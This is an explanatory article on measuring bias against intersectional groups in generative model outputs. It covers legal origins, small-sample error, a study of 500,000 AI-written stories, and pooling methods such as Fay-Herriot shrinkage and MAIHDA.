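# Auditing generative models for bias against people who belong to several small groups at once

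## What is being measured, and why small groups are hard to measure

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media in response to a written request, called a prompt. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing material. Much of its output depicts people, and a bias audit is a structured test of those depictions. The auditor collects outputs, records which group each one shows and how, and compares the groups. The simplest audits examine one attribute at a time, comparing women with men, for example, or Black people with white people. An intersectional audit examines people who share a combination of attributes, such as older Native American women, and is much harder to do well.

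### Harm done by depiction

These audits look for representational harm, the harm that a depiction does to the group it depicts. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), an output does representational harm when it further entrenches a social hierarchy that gives some groups more power and status than others. The harm has four main forms.

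- Stereotyping pins a fixed characteristic on everyone in a group. Corvi and colleagues give the sentence "Gay men are not very masculine" as an example, and they count flattering generalisations as well.
- Demeaning casts a group as lower or less worthy of respect, as in another of their examples, "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
- Making a group uniform means giving its members less variety than other people get. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) mentions GPT-4 stories about Chinese characters that kept bringing in kung fu.
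- Omission leaves a group out, or shows it in the likeness of a more dominant one. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a test of image generators in the Global South, models often replaced a regional object with its nearest Western equivalent.

The forms overlap. In *Going PLACES*, a participant from the Indian state of Karnataka noted that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. The paper classes this as stereotyping, but the output also portrays Indians as uniform and leaves out South Indians.

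Allocative harm occurs when a person loses access to something material, such as a job, a loan or medical care. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of language models that recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. Researchers have studied allocative harm more than representational harm, partly because jobs and loans are easy to count. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures in AI ethics, lists 198 for allocative harm and 104 for representational harm, though many could apply to more than one kind of harm.

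That imbalance made sense when most of these systems scored loan applicants or predicted reoffending. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that it makes less sense now. A credit-scoring system represents people only as borrowers, while a single chatbot can describe any group in any setting a user thinks of.

They also separate harms that a single output can do from harms that appear only across many outputs. The sentence about bisexuals is demeaning even if a model produces it once, but an auditor needs many outputs to see a tendency to write men as leaders and women as beautiful. Small groups are harder to audit for this second kind of harm than for the first.

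### A running example

Suppose a model writes short stories about people at work. An auditor reads each story and records the character's attributes and whether the character has a subordinate role, such as the new employee rather than the mentor, or the patient rather than the doctor. For each group, the auditor then calculates the share of stories about its members in which the character is subordinate.

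This simplifies a real study, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024), which collected 500,000 short texts from five language models between August and November 2023. The prompts asked for stories about Americans in classrooms, workplaces and relationships, and never mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Half of the prompts asked for one dominant and one subordinate character. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and similar words, and race from first names.

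In the workplace stories, Priya appeared 490 times as the subordinate character and never as the dominant one. Jamal was subordinate 154 times and dominant once. John was subordinate 2,872 times (23%) and dominant 9,659 times. Newer models have long since replaced these five, so the counts don't represent current systems, but they do show how a harm can appear in aggregate. A single story in which Priya is a grateful trainee is unremarkable, but something is wrong when she is subordinate in all 490.

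A subordinate role is only a proxy for the harm itself. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) points out that stereotyping, demeaning and other representational harms are theoretical constructs, which an auditor has to infer from something observable. An auditor can observe a character's role, but not the loss of social standing it may contribute to.

### Where intersectionality comes from

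The idea that combined groups need separate attention comes from American employment law. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant, which laid off the most recent hires first. The Eighth Circuit's decision on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts. Before 1970, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 137 in 1973 alone. In January 1974, during a recession, the plant laid off workers hired as far back as May 1968, including every Black woman in production except the janitor.

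The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule carried past discrimination forward. The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, considered sex and race separately. On sex, it found no past discrimination to carry forward, because General Motors had employed women for years, though those women were white. On race, it thought the claim belonged with another lawsuit against the same company. The court wrote that the plaintiffs could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It feared that allowing combined claims would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

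The Eighth Circuit upheld part of the result on other grounds but said it did not "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, a legal commentary, describes how two other federal appeals courts later accepted claims that combined race and sex. One of them, the Fifth Circuit, held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it does not discriminate against Black men or white women.

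The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), using *DeGraffenreid* as the first of three cases. Intersectionality is the thesis that systems such as racism and sexism act together, so nobody can understand their joint effect by studying each alone. Crenshaw wrote that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or cars from several at once, can injure the person standing in the middle.

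Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that Black women sometimes face the discrimination that white women face, sometimes the discrimination that Black men face, often both together, and sometimes a kind specific to Black women. Only the last kind can't be described as race discrimination, sex discrimination, or the sum of the two. Auditors who cite her disagree about which of the four to look for, and later scholars of intersectionality doubt that a table of groups can capture intersectionality at all.

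In another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the size of the sample was decisive. Moore, a Black woman, had statistics that showed a significant gap between men and women in supervisory jobs, and a smaller one between Black and white men. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use figures on Black women only. There were so few of them that promoting two would have brought their number in supervisory jobs up to the expected level, and the court declined to find discrimination from so small a shortfall. Crenshaw observes that a sample that small could not have proved Moore's case, whatever the employer had done.

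### How a fair-looking average can hide a cell

The reasoning in *DeGraffenreid* also appears in software audits. Gohar and Cheng (2023) note in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* that a system can look fair on race and fair on gender and still be unfair to a group at their intersection. To see how, suppose the model writes the same number of workplace stories about each of four groups, and the share with a subordinate character, using invented figures, is as follows.

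| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black characters | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| White characters | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Black and white characters together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An auditor who compares women with men finds that the model makes 30% of each group subordinate, and one who compares Black characters with white ones finds the same. Only the table's inner cells, which combine race and gender, show that the model makes Black women subordinate twice as often as Black men or white women.

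Each of the four inner entries is a cell, the set of people, prompts or outputs that share one particular combination of attribute values. Four cells are easy to fill. The trouble is that the number of cells is a product, so every new attribute multiplies it. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, work through a list with three two-valued attributes (sexual orientation is one), gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

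2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 cells.

The list leaves out age, and adding five age bands would bring the total to 12,960 cells. Even without age, 20,000 stories spread evenly over the 2,592 cells would put fewer than eight in each, and real data is never spread evenly.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"There is too little data on this group" can mean three things, and they call for different responses.

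If a group is rare in a model's training data, the model has little to go on when it writes about that group and may fall back on clichés. This rarity is a cause of bias, but it does not stop auditors from measuring the bias. An auditor can request ten thousand stories about Samoan accountants and measure precisely how often the model makes them subordinate, even if few Samoan accountants appeared in the training data, though the extra stories do not reduce the bias.

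Or the group may be rare in the evaluation data, the outputs and human judgements on which the audit rests. The auditor then cannot tell whether the model treats the group well or badly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how an audit can then raise false alarms about groups that the system treats no differently, and miss real bias. Scarcity in the evaluation data, which was Moore's problem in court, is the only one of the three that is purely a sampling problem and that more data of the same sort would solve.

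Finally, a group may be rare in the model's own outputs. When a prompt leaves identity open, models tend to converge on majority populations and minorities nearly disappear, according to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026). Shieh and colleagues found that the five models they studied produced hardly any first names with even a 10% likelihood of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native person. In four of the models, characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total, and those who did appear mostly had names typical of white people. With so few characters to count, the researchers had to drop several groups from their closer analysis of subordinate roles.

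This absence is a result rather than missing data, because omission is one of the harms under audit. An auditor can fill the empty cell by asking for Native American characters, to learn how the model portrays them on request. But the new stories don't show that the model would hardly have written about them unless asked.

### How far a small sample can mislead

Sampling error is the gap between the rate in a sample and the true rate, which an auditor would find with unlimited stories. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* independent stories.

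If the model makes the character subordinate 20% of the time in a given cell, an estimate of that rate from 8 stories has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/8), or 14 percentage points. With 800 stories, the standard error is 1.4 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many stories.

When the true rate is 20%, an error of 14 points makes the measured rate very imprecise. There is a 17% chance that none of the eight stories has a subordinate character, which would make the model appear unbiased, and a 6% chance that at least four do, which would put the measured rate at 50% or more.

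An auditor might accept those odds for a single cell, but across a whole grid they produce many misleading results. Suppose a model treats every group the same, with a true rate of 20% in all 2,592 cells, and an auditor codes eight stories for each cell. That is 20,736 stories, a heavy load for human readers. On average, about 435 cells would still show no subordinate characters, and about 146 would show a rate of at least 50%. If the auditor then published a list of the worst-treated groups, every group on it would be there by chance. With a biased model, the same noise would make it hard to tell which groups really fare badly.

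### Five views of what to do

Researchers disagree about how to measure bias against small groups. Some hold that each combination should have its own figure, computed from its own data alone, and that auditors should collect more data when a group has too little. Others would let small groups borrow information from larger ones that resemble them, as government statisticians do for districts where a survey reached few people. Others search for whichever group the model treats worst instead of trying to produce a figure for every group. Some researchers reserve the word "intersectional" for harm greater than the separate effects of each attribute added together, so a high rate for Black women would not qualify if the effects of race and gender already added up to it. Critics who stay closest to Crenshaw's account of power object to sorting people into combinations of attributes at all, because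 they think it misses the harm.

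## The view that each combination should be measured directly

Supporters of direct measurement want a direct estimate for every cell, meaning a figure computed only from that cell's own data. To learn how a model portrays older Native American women, an auditor collects stories about them and bases the counts only on those stories, not on stories about older women or Native Americans in general.

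The main attraction of a direct estimate is that it assumes nothing about which groups resemble each other. If a model treats Black women differently from both Black men and white women, an auditor can't detect this from figures on Black men and white women alone. Direct estimates are also easy to check, because anyone with the same outputs can repeat the count. A shortage of data is less serious than in a survey of people, because an auditor can ask a model for more stories about any group.

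In *Gender Shades* (2018), an early success from computer vision, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They sorted the faces into four cells by skin type and gender, then computed each program's error rate in each cell. No program got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. They knew which cell each photograph belonged to, whereas an auditor reading a story about an invented character has to work out the character's cell before counting anything.

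### Counting characters in 500,000 stories

Shieh and colleagues took on that task in the study behind the running example. They ran each of 100 prompts 1,000 times on each of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2). The prompts covered 50 scenarios: 15 in classrooms, 15 at work and 20 between partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario had a power-neutral version, such as a doctor working an overtime shift, and a power-laden version with a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a doctor treating a patient in need.

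The prompts did not specify a character's identity, whereas prompts at the time usually did ("The Black woman works as a ..."). Specifying identity tests a model's associations, but it misses the bias people encounter when they ask for an ordinary story.

A fine-tuned language model then extracted names and gendered words. The researchers checked it against 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand. About 98% of what it extracted was correct, and it found 97% of the gender references and 99% of the names.

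The researchers linked first names to race using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. They divided each name among races by probability. Priya is 68% likely to be an Asian person's name, so each Priya added 0.68 to the count of Asian characters and the remainder to other races. They took names for Middle Eastern and North African people and for Pacific Islanders from Wikipedia, because the voter records have no category for the first group and merge the second with Asians. All the racial figures below are uncertain because a first name is an imperfect guide to race.

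Two ratios summarise the counts. The representation ratio measures omission in the power-neutral stories:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

A ratio of 1 means parity. The median ratio across the five models was 1.34 for white characters in workplace stories, 0.66 for Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters. The ratio was 0.10 for non-binary characters and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people.

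The subordination ratio applies to the power-laden stories:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters

Each of these stories has one character in each role, so the ratio converts roughly into the share from the running example. A ratio of 1 means that half of the group's characters are subordinate, and a ratio of 3 means that three quarters are. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study, report these ratios for Asian characters:

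| | Classroom | Workplace | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.45 | 3.75 | 2.18 |
| Asian men | 7.70 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Asian women were mostly star students in the classroom stories but mostly the junior or needy person in the workplace stories. Asian men were overwhelmingly struggling students, while their workplace figure was statistically indistinguishable from 1. A single figure for Asian characters would have blended these opposite patterns, so the table is good evidence for measuring each combination directly.

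The ratios generally grew as names became more distinctive of one race. To capture this, the researchers recomputed the ratio at every threshold of racial likelihood from 1% to 100%, using only names above the threshold, and took the median. Of the 120 medians for minoritised characters (four races, two genders, five models and three settings), 104 showed subordination, compared with 1 of 30 for white characters. The median ratio for Latino students in Claude 2.0's classroom stories was 1,308.6.

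Ratios that large come from very small denominators. In a published summary of the study, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. One more star student named Juan would have halved the ratio. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that the counts leave plausible, runs from about 250 to more than 50,000. The direction of the disparity is therefore beyond doubt, but its exact size is very uncertain.

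The rarest groups, such as Native Americans, had too few characters to calculate these medians. Non-binary characters tended to be subordinate whatever their race, but the result was not statistically significant for most races. The researchers therefore searched the stories for identity words and read what they found.

- "Inuit" turned up 13 times in subordinate roles and never in a dominant one. In 12 of the 13 cases, the character was a sick patient. If those 13 stories are a fair sample, the true share of sick patients lies somewhere between 64% and nearly 100%.
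- Alex, a non-binary character, appeared in 32 stories about couples and money, and relied on a partner's support in all 32. Among straight couples in such stories, the man was dominant 66% of the time.
- In the relationship stories, "Native American" appeared 19 times in dominant roles and 8 times in subordinate ones. That gives a subordination ratio of about 0.4, which looks favourable. But in 18 of the 19 dominant roles, the character was teaching someone an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

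The first two cases show that a small cell can support a firm conclusion when the pattern is extreme enough. The third shows that the ratio is an incomplete measure of bias, because a model can put a group in charge and stereotype it in the same story.

### What newer models do

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same 500,000 stories to examine nationality, which the original study had left out. In the power-laden stories, 145 references to a foreign nationality described the dominant character and 8,919 described the subordinate one. No dominant character was linked to an African country. Anyone can reuse raw outputs and counts in this way, which is part of the case for direct estimates.

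They then ran each of the 50 power-laden prompts on GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times for each of 195 countries. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and in all 172 that character was subordinate. For prompts about someone from the United States, 21 of 1,500 stories did so, or 1.4%.

In the older stories with power-laden prompts, of which there were 250,000, the rate was 3.6%. The newer model therefore seems to have cast foreigners as subordinates less than half as often, although a change in the wording of the prompts may explain some of the drop. It still never cast one as the dominant character. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the newer rate with 1.8%, the share of all 500,000 older stories. That comparison is less fair because half of those stories had power-neutral prompts.

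For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 recent models. Each prompt fixed one attribute value, such as "non-binary", and they recorded which other attributes the model gave the character. They tested every pair of values separately. They counted a pair only if the second value appeared with the first at least twice as often as usual and the association passed a significance test adjusted for the number of pairs. Then 247 people in the UK judged which pairs reinforced harmful stereotypes.

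Every model produced some of these associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. However, these associations combine only two attributes, and each model wrote just 36 stories per attribute value in each language, too few to divide much further.

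Omission has changed more than stereotyping has. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people to match answers to a personality test. GPT-4o made 29% of them non-binary, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 35% of them Asian. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. Overall, the models overrepresented women and Hispanic and Asian workers, and underrepresented white and Black workers.

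These results show that a group missing from one model's output can be over-represented in another's, so an auditor who relies on direct estimates has to keep making new ones. Newer models might not put more non-binary characters in their stories, though, because the results come from a different task, inventing profiles.

### Age and gender together

Age has an advantage over race in this kind of audit because official statistics record its true value. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. But in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. On IMDb, where the researchers could use celebrities' true ages, the women were on average 6.5 years younger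 than the men.

The researchers found the same slant in text. They placed 3,495 occupations and other social roles on two scales, female to male and young to old, according to the associations in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the scales had a correlation of 0.87, so roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older people. The other eight models followed the same pattern.

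The researchers also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write almost 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the prompts included an applicant's name, and the researchers closely matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and implied age. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them about 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Higher age raised men's scores more than women's, and older men scored highest, but among young applicants women outscored men. An audit of gender alone would miss that reversal because it would average across ages. Men gained only about 0.04 points more than women per year of age, or 1.2 points over thirty years, but a recruiter who interviews only the top few applicants could still reject people over a gap of that size.

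The researchers in effect fitted one straight line per gender through applicants of all ages, so those scores are not strictly direct estimates. The score for 60-year-old women, for example, also draws on résumés of 30-year-old women.

### When a group never appears

Suppose an auditor reads *n* stories from prompts that leave identity open and finds no Samoan characters. If the true share of Samoan characters is *p* and the stories are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

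(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an auditor generates 300 stories and none has a Samoan character, the true share of stories with one could still be as high as 1%. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, the auditor needs about 3,000 stories before the group's absence starts to show under-representation. With 1,000 stories, a model that represented the group in exact proportion would still leave it out of all of them 37% of the time. The auditor needs more stories if repeated runs of one prompt resemble each other, as they often do.

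The rule gives a tighter upper bound when the sample is larger. Shieh and colleagues found no character named Ahmed in 250,000 power-neutral stories, so the upper bound for that name is 12 per million stories. The name appeared 216 times in the power-laden stories, always for the subordinate character.

An auditor who checks a whole grid for missing groups needs a stricter standard, since every extra cell is another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to hold the chance of at least one false alarm across the grid, called the family-wise error rate, at 5%. It divides the 5% by the number of cells. For a grid of 2,592 cells, the 3 in the rule becomes 10.9, and the 3,000 stories become about 10,900, which is still a small number for a language model to generate.

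The population figure can be harder to get than the stories. Guilbeault and colleagues had no census data that gave both age and gender for individual occupations, so they compared whole industries. For a combination of four or five attributes, an auditor may have no reliable population share to judge the model against.

### Deciding whether a gap is real

When a combination has some data, the auditor must decide whether its rate really differs from everyone else's. Auditors often flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 percentage points, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace this fixed threshold with a test that accounts for the amount of data.

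The method was designed for programs that make yes-or-no decisions, but it can also be applied to the running example. The auditor sorts the stories into four categories, according to whether the character belongs to the group and whether the character is subordinate. The gap is the share of characters in the group who are subordinate minus the share outside it.

If each of the four categories has at least 30 stories, the test approximates the sampling error with a normal distribution, or bell curve. It flags the group if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

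If any category has a count below 30, the bell curve is unreliable, so the test uses a Bayesian method instead. This method starts with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the ways of dividing a whole into shares. Here, it treats every division among the four categories as equally likely. The method updates this distribution with the observed counts, draws many sets of four shares from it, and calculates the gap for each set. The middle 95% of those gaps form a credible interval, and the test flags the group if the interval excludes zero.

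Ferrara and colleagues tried this on two standard datasets, COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Adult (personal incomes). They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a new prediction program each time, and compared their test with the 10-point rule. For one small group of defendants, the rule found unfairness in about half of the splits, so its result depended on how the data was split. The new test found no clear gap in any of them. In the income data, the new test detected a gap of less than 10 points for a large group, which the rule missed.

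They also worked out how small a group can be before the test becomes useless. If 30% of all people get a bad outcome, the test flags a group of ten only if at least six of its members get one. If 90% of all people get a bad outcome, the test flags even a group in which everyone gets one only if it has at least 35 members. For a smaller group, a result of "no significant gap" is not evidence of fair treatment, because the test could not have found a gap.

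The procedure examines one group at a time, which becomes a problem on a large grid. If a cell has eight stories and the subordinate rate elsewhere is 20%, the test flags the cell if at least four of the eight characters are subordinate. It would therefore raise about 146 false alarms in the earlier example of an unbiased model. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of them, but the test then flags a cell only if all eight characters are subordinate, so it would miss most real bias.

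Supporters of direct measurement answer that auditors can generate more stories. With prompts that name the group, roughly 140 stories per cell would give the corrected test an 80% chance of detecting a cell whose true rate was 40% instead of 20%. The whole grid would need about 360,000 stories, fewer than Shieh and colleagues collected in 2023.

The answer works for anything a program can count reliably, such as a character's role. It works less well where the audit depends on people's judgement of what is demeaning or stereotyped. Le Jeune and colleagues had about eight raters for each pair of attributes, all in the UK. Prompting a model for more outputs does not increase the number of older Native American women available to judge them.

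## The view that small groups should borrow information from larger ones

An auditor who has only eight coded stories about older Native American women usually has hundreds about other women, other older people and other Native Americans. Supporters of pooling argue that the other stories are also evidence about how the model treats the small group, and that a good estimate should use them.

Government statisticians have long borrowed information from larger groups to make estimates for small ones. A survey large enough to estimate income in a whole state may reach only a handful of people in each county. In the early 1990s, the US Congress nonetheless required regular poverty estimates for counties and school districts. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) reviews the methods that make such estimates possible. In small-area estimation, as the field is called, an "area"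 can also be a group of people who share an age band, a sex and other characteristics, so each cell in a bias audit is a small area.

### Weighing a cell's own data against a prediction

The statisticians Fay and Herriot published the standard model in 1979. It consists of two equations for each cell:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = regression prediction + cell effect

The regression prediction comes from a formula fitted to all the cells at once. In a bias audit, the simplest choice is the additive prediction, which starts from the overall rate and adds a main effect for each attribute value, meaning the shift in the model's output linked to that value on its own. Suppose the model portrays 20% of all characters as subordinate, and the main effects are 1 point for women, 1 point for older people and 2 points for Native Americans. The additive prediction for older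 Native American women is 24%.

The cell effect is the gap between the true rate and that prediction. When the prediction is additive, this gap is the interaction, which is the part of the true rate that is specific to the combination of groups.

Main effects are much easier to estimate than individual cells. An additive model needs only 25 numbers to predict all 2,592 cells in the earlier grid, so 20,736 stories provide about 830 stories per number but only eight per cell.

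An auditor therefore has two imperfect figures for the same cell. The direct estimate misses the truth by the sampling error, whose variance (its average squared size) is *V*. The prediction misses it by the cell effect, whose variance across cells is *A*. If the auditor averages the two figures, with weight *w* on the direct estimate and 1 − *w* on the prediction, the expected squared error is

*w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²*A*.

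This is smallest when *w* equals

*g* = *A*/(*A* + *V*),

so the best estimate is

pooled estimate = *g* × direct estimate + (1 − *g*) × prediction.

The derivation assumes that the prediction is known exactly and that the two errors are unrelated, but not that either error follows a bell curve. Datta and Ghosh show that if *A* and *V* are known, this kind of weighting has the smallest expected squared error of any unbiased linear method, even when the auditor has to estimate the regression.

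Statisticians call the technique partial pooling, or shrinkage, because it shrinks the gap between each direct estimate and its prediction. Setting *g* to 1 would give the direct estimate alone, and setting it to 0 would ignore the cell's own data.

### The running example

Suppose four of the eight stories about older Native American women make the character subordinate. The direct estimate is then 50%, while the additive prediction is 24%. Suppose also that *A* is 0.0025, so true rates typically differ from their additive predictions by about 5 percentage points. Eight stories are too few to estimate *V* reliably, so the auditor can base it on the overall rate of 20%, which gives 0.2 × 0.8/*n*, or 0.16/*n*.

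With eight stories, *V* is 0.02 and *g* is 0.11, so the pooled estimate is 0.11 × 50% + 0.89 × 24%, or 27%. If the direct estimate were still 50% after 200 stories, *g* would be 0.76 and the pooled estimate would be 44%.

| Stories in the cell | Typical error of the direct estimate | Weight on the direct estimate (*g*) | Pooled estimate | Typical error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
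| 8 | 14.1 points | 0.11 | 27% | 4.7 points |
| 64 | 5.0 points | 0.50 | 37% | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.76 | 44% | 2.5 points |
| 576 | 1.7 points | 0.90 | 47% | 1.6 points |

With eight stories, pooling cuts the typical error by two thirds, but nearly all of that gain comes from the prediction, which would have a typical error of 5 points on its own. With several hundred stories per cell, pooling makes little difference, so the choice between pooled and direct estimates matters most when data is expensive.

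The typical errors are averages over many cells. If the true rate for older Native American women were 50%, the pooled estimate from samples of eight stories would average 27%. Under the model, such a cell is almost impossible, because its effect of 26 points is more than five times the typical cell effect. Critics therefore object that pooling can conceal harm to the smallest groups.

The method draws on a result that the statistician Charles Stein proved in 1956. He showed that, for three or more averages, a shrinkage estimate has a smaller expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true values are. This result has the same limit, because it covers only the total error, and the estimate for a particular cell can still be less accurate than the direct one.

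### Learning how much the cells differ

In practice, an auditor has to estimate *A* from the same data. The average squared gap between the direct estimates and their predictions should be about *A* + *V*, so subtracting *V* leaves an estimate of *A*.

This step keeps a list of the worst-treated groups from showing large disparities that do not exist. In the earlier example of an unbiased model, about 146 of the 2,592 cells had a measured rate of at least 50% by chance. But the rates would vary across cells no more than sampling error would produce, so the estimate of *A* would be close to zero. Even if chance pushed it up to 0.001, *g* would be only about 0.05, and a cell with a measured rate of 50% would get a pooled estimate of 21%.

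Estimating *A* takes many cells as well as many stories. If the true value of *A* is 0.0025 and each cell has eight stories, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0006 on the full grid but about 0.0065 on a grid of 32 cells, more than twice *A*. With the smaller grid, the auditor might conclude that the cells do not differ, or that they differ far more than they do.

The pooled estimate also depends on *V*. An auditor who counts repeated runs of a prompt as independent will underestimate *V* and shrink too little. Suppose the 200 stories in the table come from ten prompts, with 20 stories each, and the outcomes of two stories from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. *V* is then almost three times as large as the formula for independent stories gives, so the correct weight falls from 0.76 to 0.52, and the pooled estimate from 44% to about 37%.

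### Reweighting to a known population

Auditors often want an estimate for a larger group as well as for each cell, but the mix of cells in an audit seldom matches the mix in the population. Poststratification corrects for this by weighting each cell's estimate by the cell's known share of the population.

In the earlier table with invented figures, equal numbers of stories about Black women (40% subordinate) and white women (20%) gave 30% for women overall. If Black women were 15% of the women in the relevant population, the reweighted figure would be 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 20%, or 23%. The reweighted figure describes the population better, but a small group has little influence on it, so the cell estimates are still needed.

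Multilevel regression with poststratification pools information through a regression with cell effects, then weights the resulting estimates by population shares. Osayande and Bzdok, in *Bayesian Multilevel Regression and Poststratification for Dynamic Diversity-Aware Modeling*, propose it as a tool for fairness research. They try it on data about the cognitive development of more than 11,000 American children, using census weights.

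Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply a related method to language models, with conversation topics as the cells. They try to correct for the fact that users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down tend to be unusually pleased or, more often, unusually annoyed. They took a public dataset of chatbot answers rated by GPT-4, treated those ratings as the truth, and simulated users who gave feedback selectively.

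The raw average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions of the model that pooled across topics but had no outside information about who responds did little better, missing by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points only when the researchers added rough knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback.

Pooling reduces noise, but it does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of a group. If only the most offended members of a group volunteer to rate a model's stories, auditors who borrow ratings from other groups still will not learn what the rest of that group thinks.

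### The epidemiologists' version

Epidemiologists arrived at almost the same model from a different starting point. Their method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), treats a combination of attributes as a setting that people share, much as pupils share a school. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people, grouped into 384 cells by sex, race, education, income and age.

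The analysis fits two models. The null model describes each person's result as an overall mean plus a cell effect plus an individual deviation, and it pulls every cell toward the overall mean. The main effects model adds the attributes, so it pulls each cell toward its additive prediction, and the cell effect becomes the interaction. In both, the weight on a cell's own average is

between-cell variance ÷ (between-cell variance + individual variance/*n*),

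which is Fay and Herriot's *g* in other symbols.

Evans and colleagues prefer the main effects model for estimating individual cells because a cell's additive prediction is likely to be closer to the truth than a single average for everyone. The model covers all 384 cells with 13 coefficients and one between-cell variance, while a conventional regression with every interaction needs 384 coefficients. Evans and colleagues cite simulations in which the method stayed accurate with about ten people per cell on average, but they caution that researchers have not thoroughly tested how far this result generalises.

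MAIHDA also produces two summary figures:

- The variance partition coefficient is the share of all the variation between individuals that lies between cells in the null model. At 0%, knowing a person's cell would tell a researcher nothing about that person's result. At 100%, everyone in a cell would have the same result.
- The proportional change in variance is the share of the between-cell variance that disappears when the main effects enter the model. Whatever remains is interaction.

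In the simulated data, these figures are 9.4% and 91.4%. Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) note in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* that in real populations, too, the first figure is usually small and the second large. *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities*, a study of German students, found that differences between cells accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in three measures of mental health. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, main effects explained 86% of the variance between cells and interactions explained the other 14%.

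*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* reports a larger figure, with 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider lying between cells. Age alone accounted for 48.4% of that between-cell variance, and gender for 5.0%.

The gaps between groups can be large even when the variance partition coefficient is small. In an analysis of birthweight that Evans and colleagues describe, the predicted averages of the heaviest and lightest cells were 388 grams apart, but only 2.9% of the variation among single births lay between cells because birthweight varies a great deal within every cell.

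The same is true of yes-or-no outcomes such as subordination. In the running example, the variance is about 0.16 for individual stories and 0.0025 for interactions, so interactions make up only 1.5% of the combined variance. Yet roughly one in six pairs of cells with the same additive prediction would have true rates more than 10 percentage points apart.

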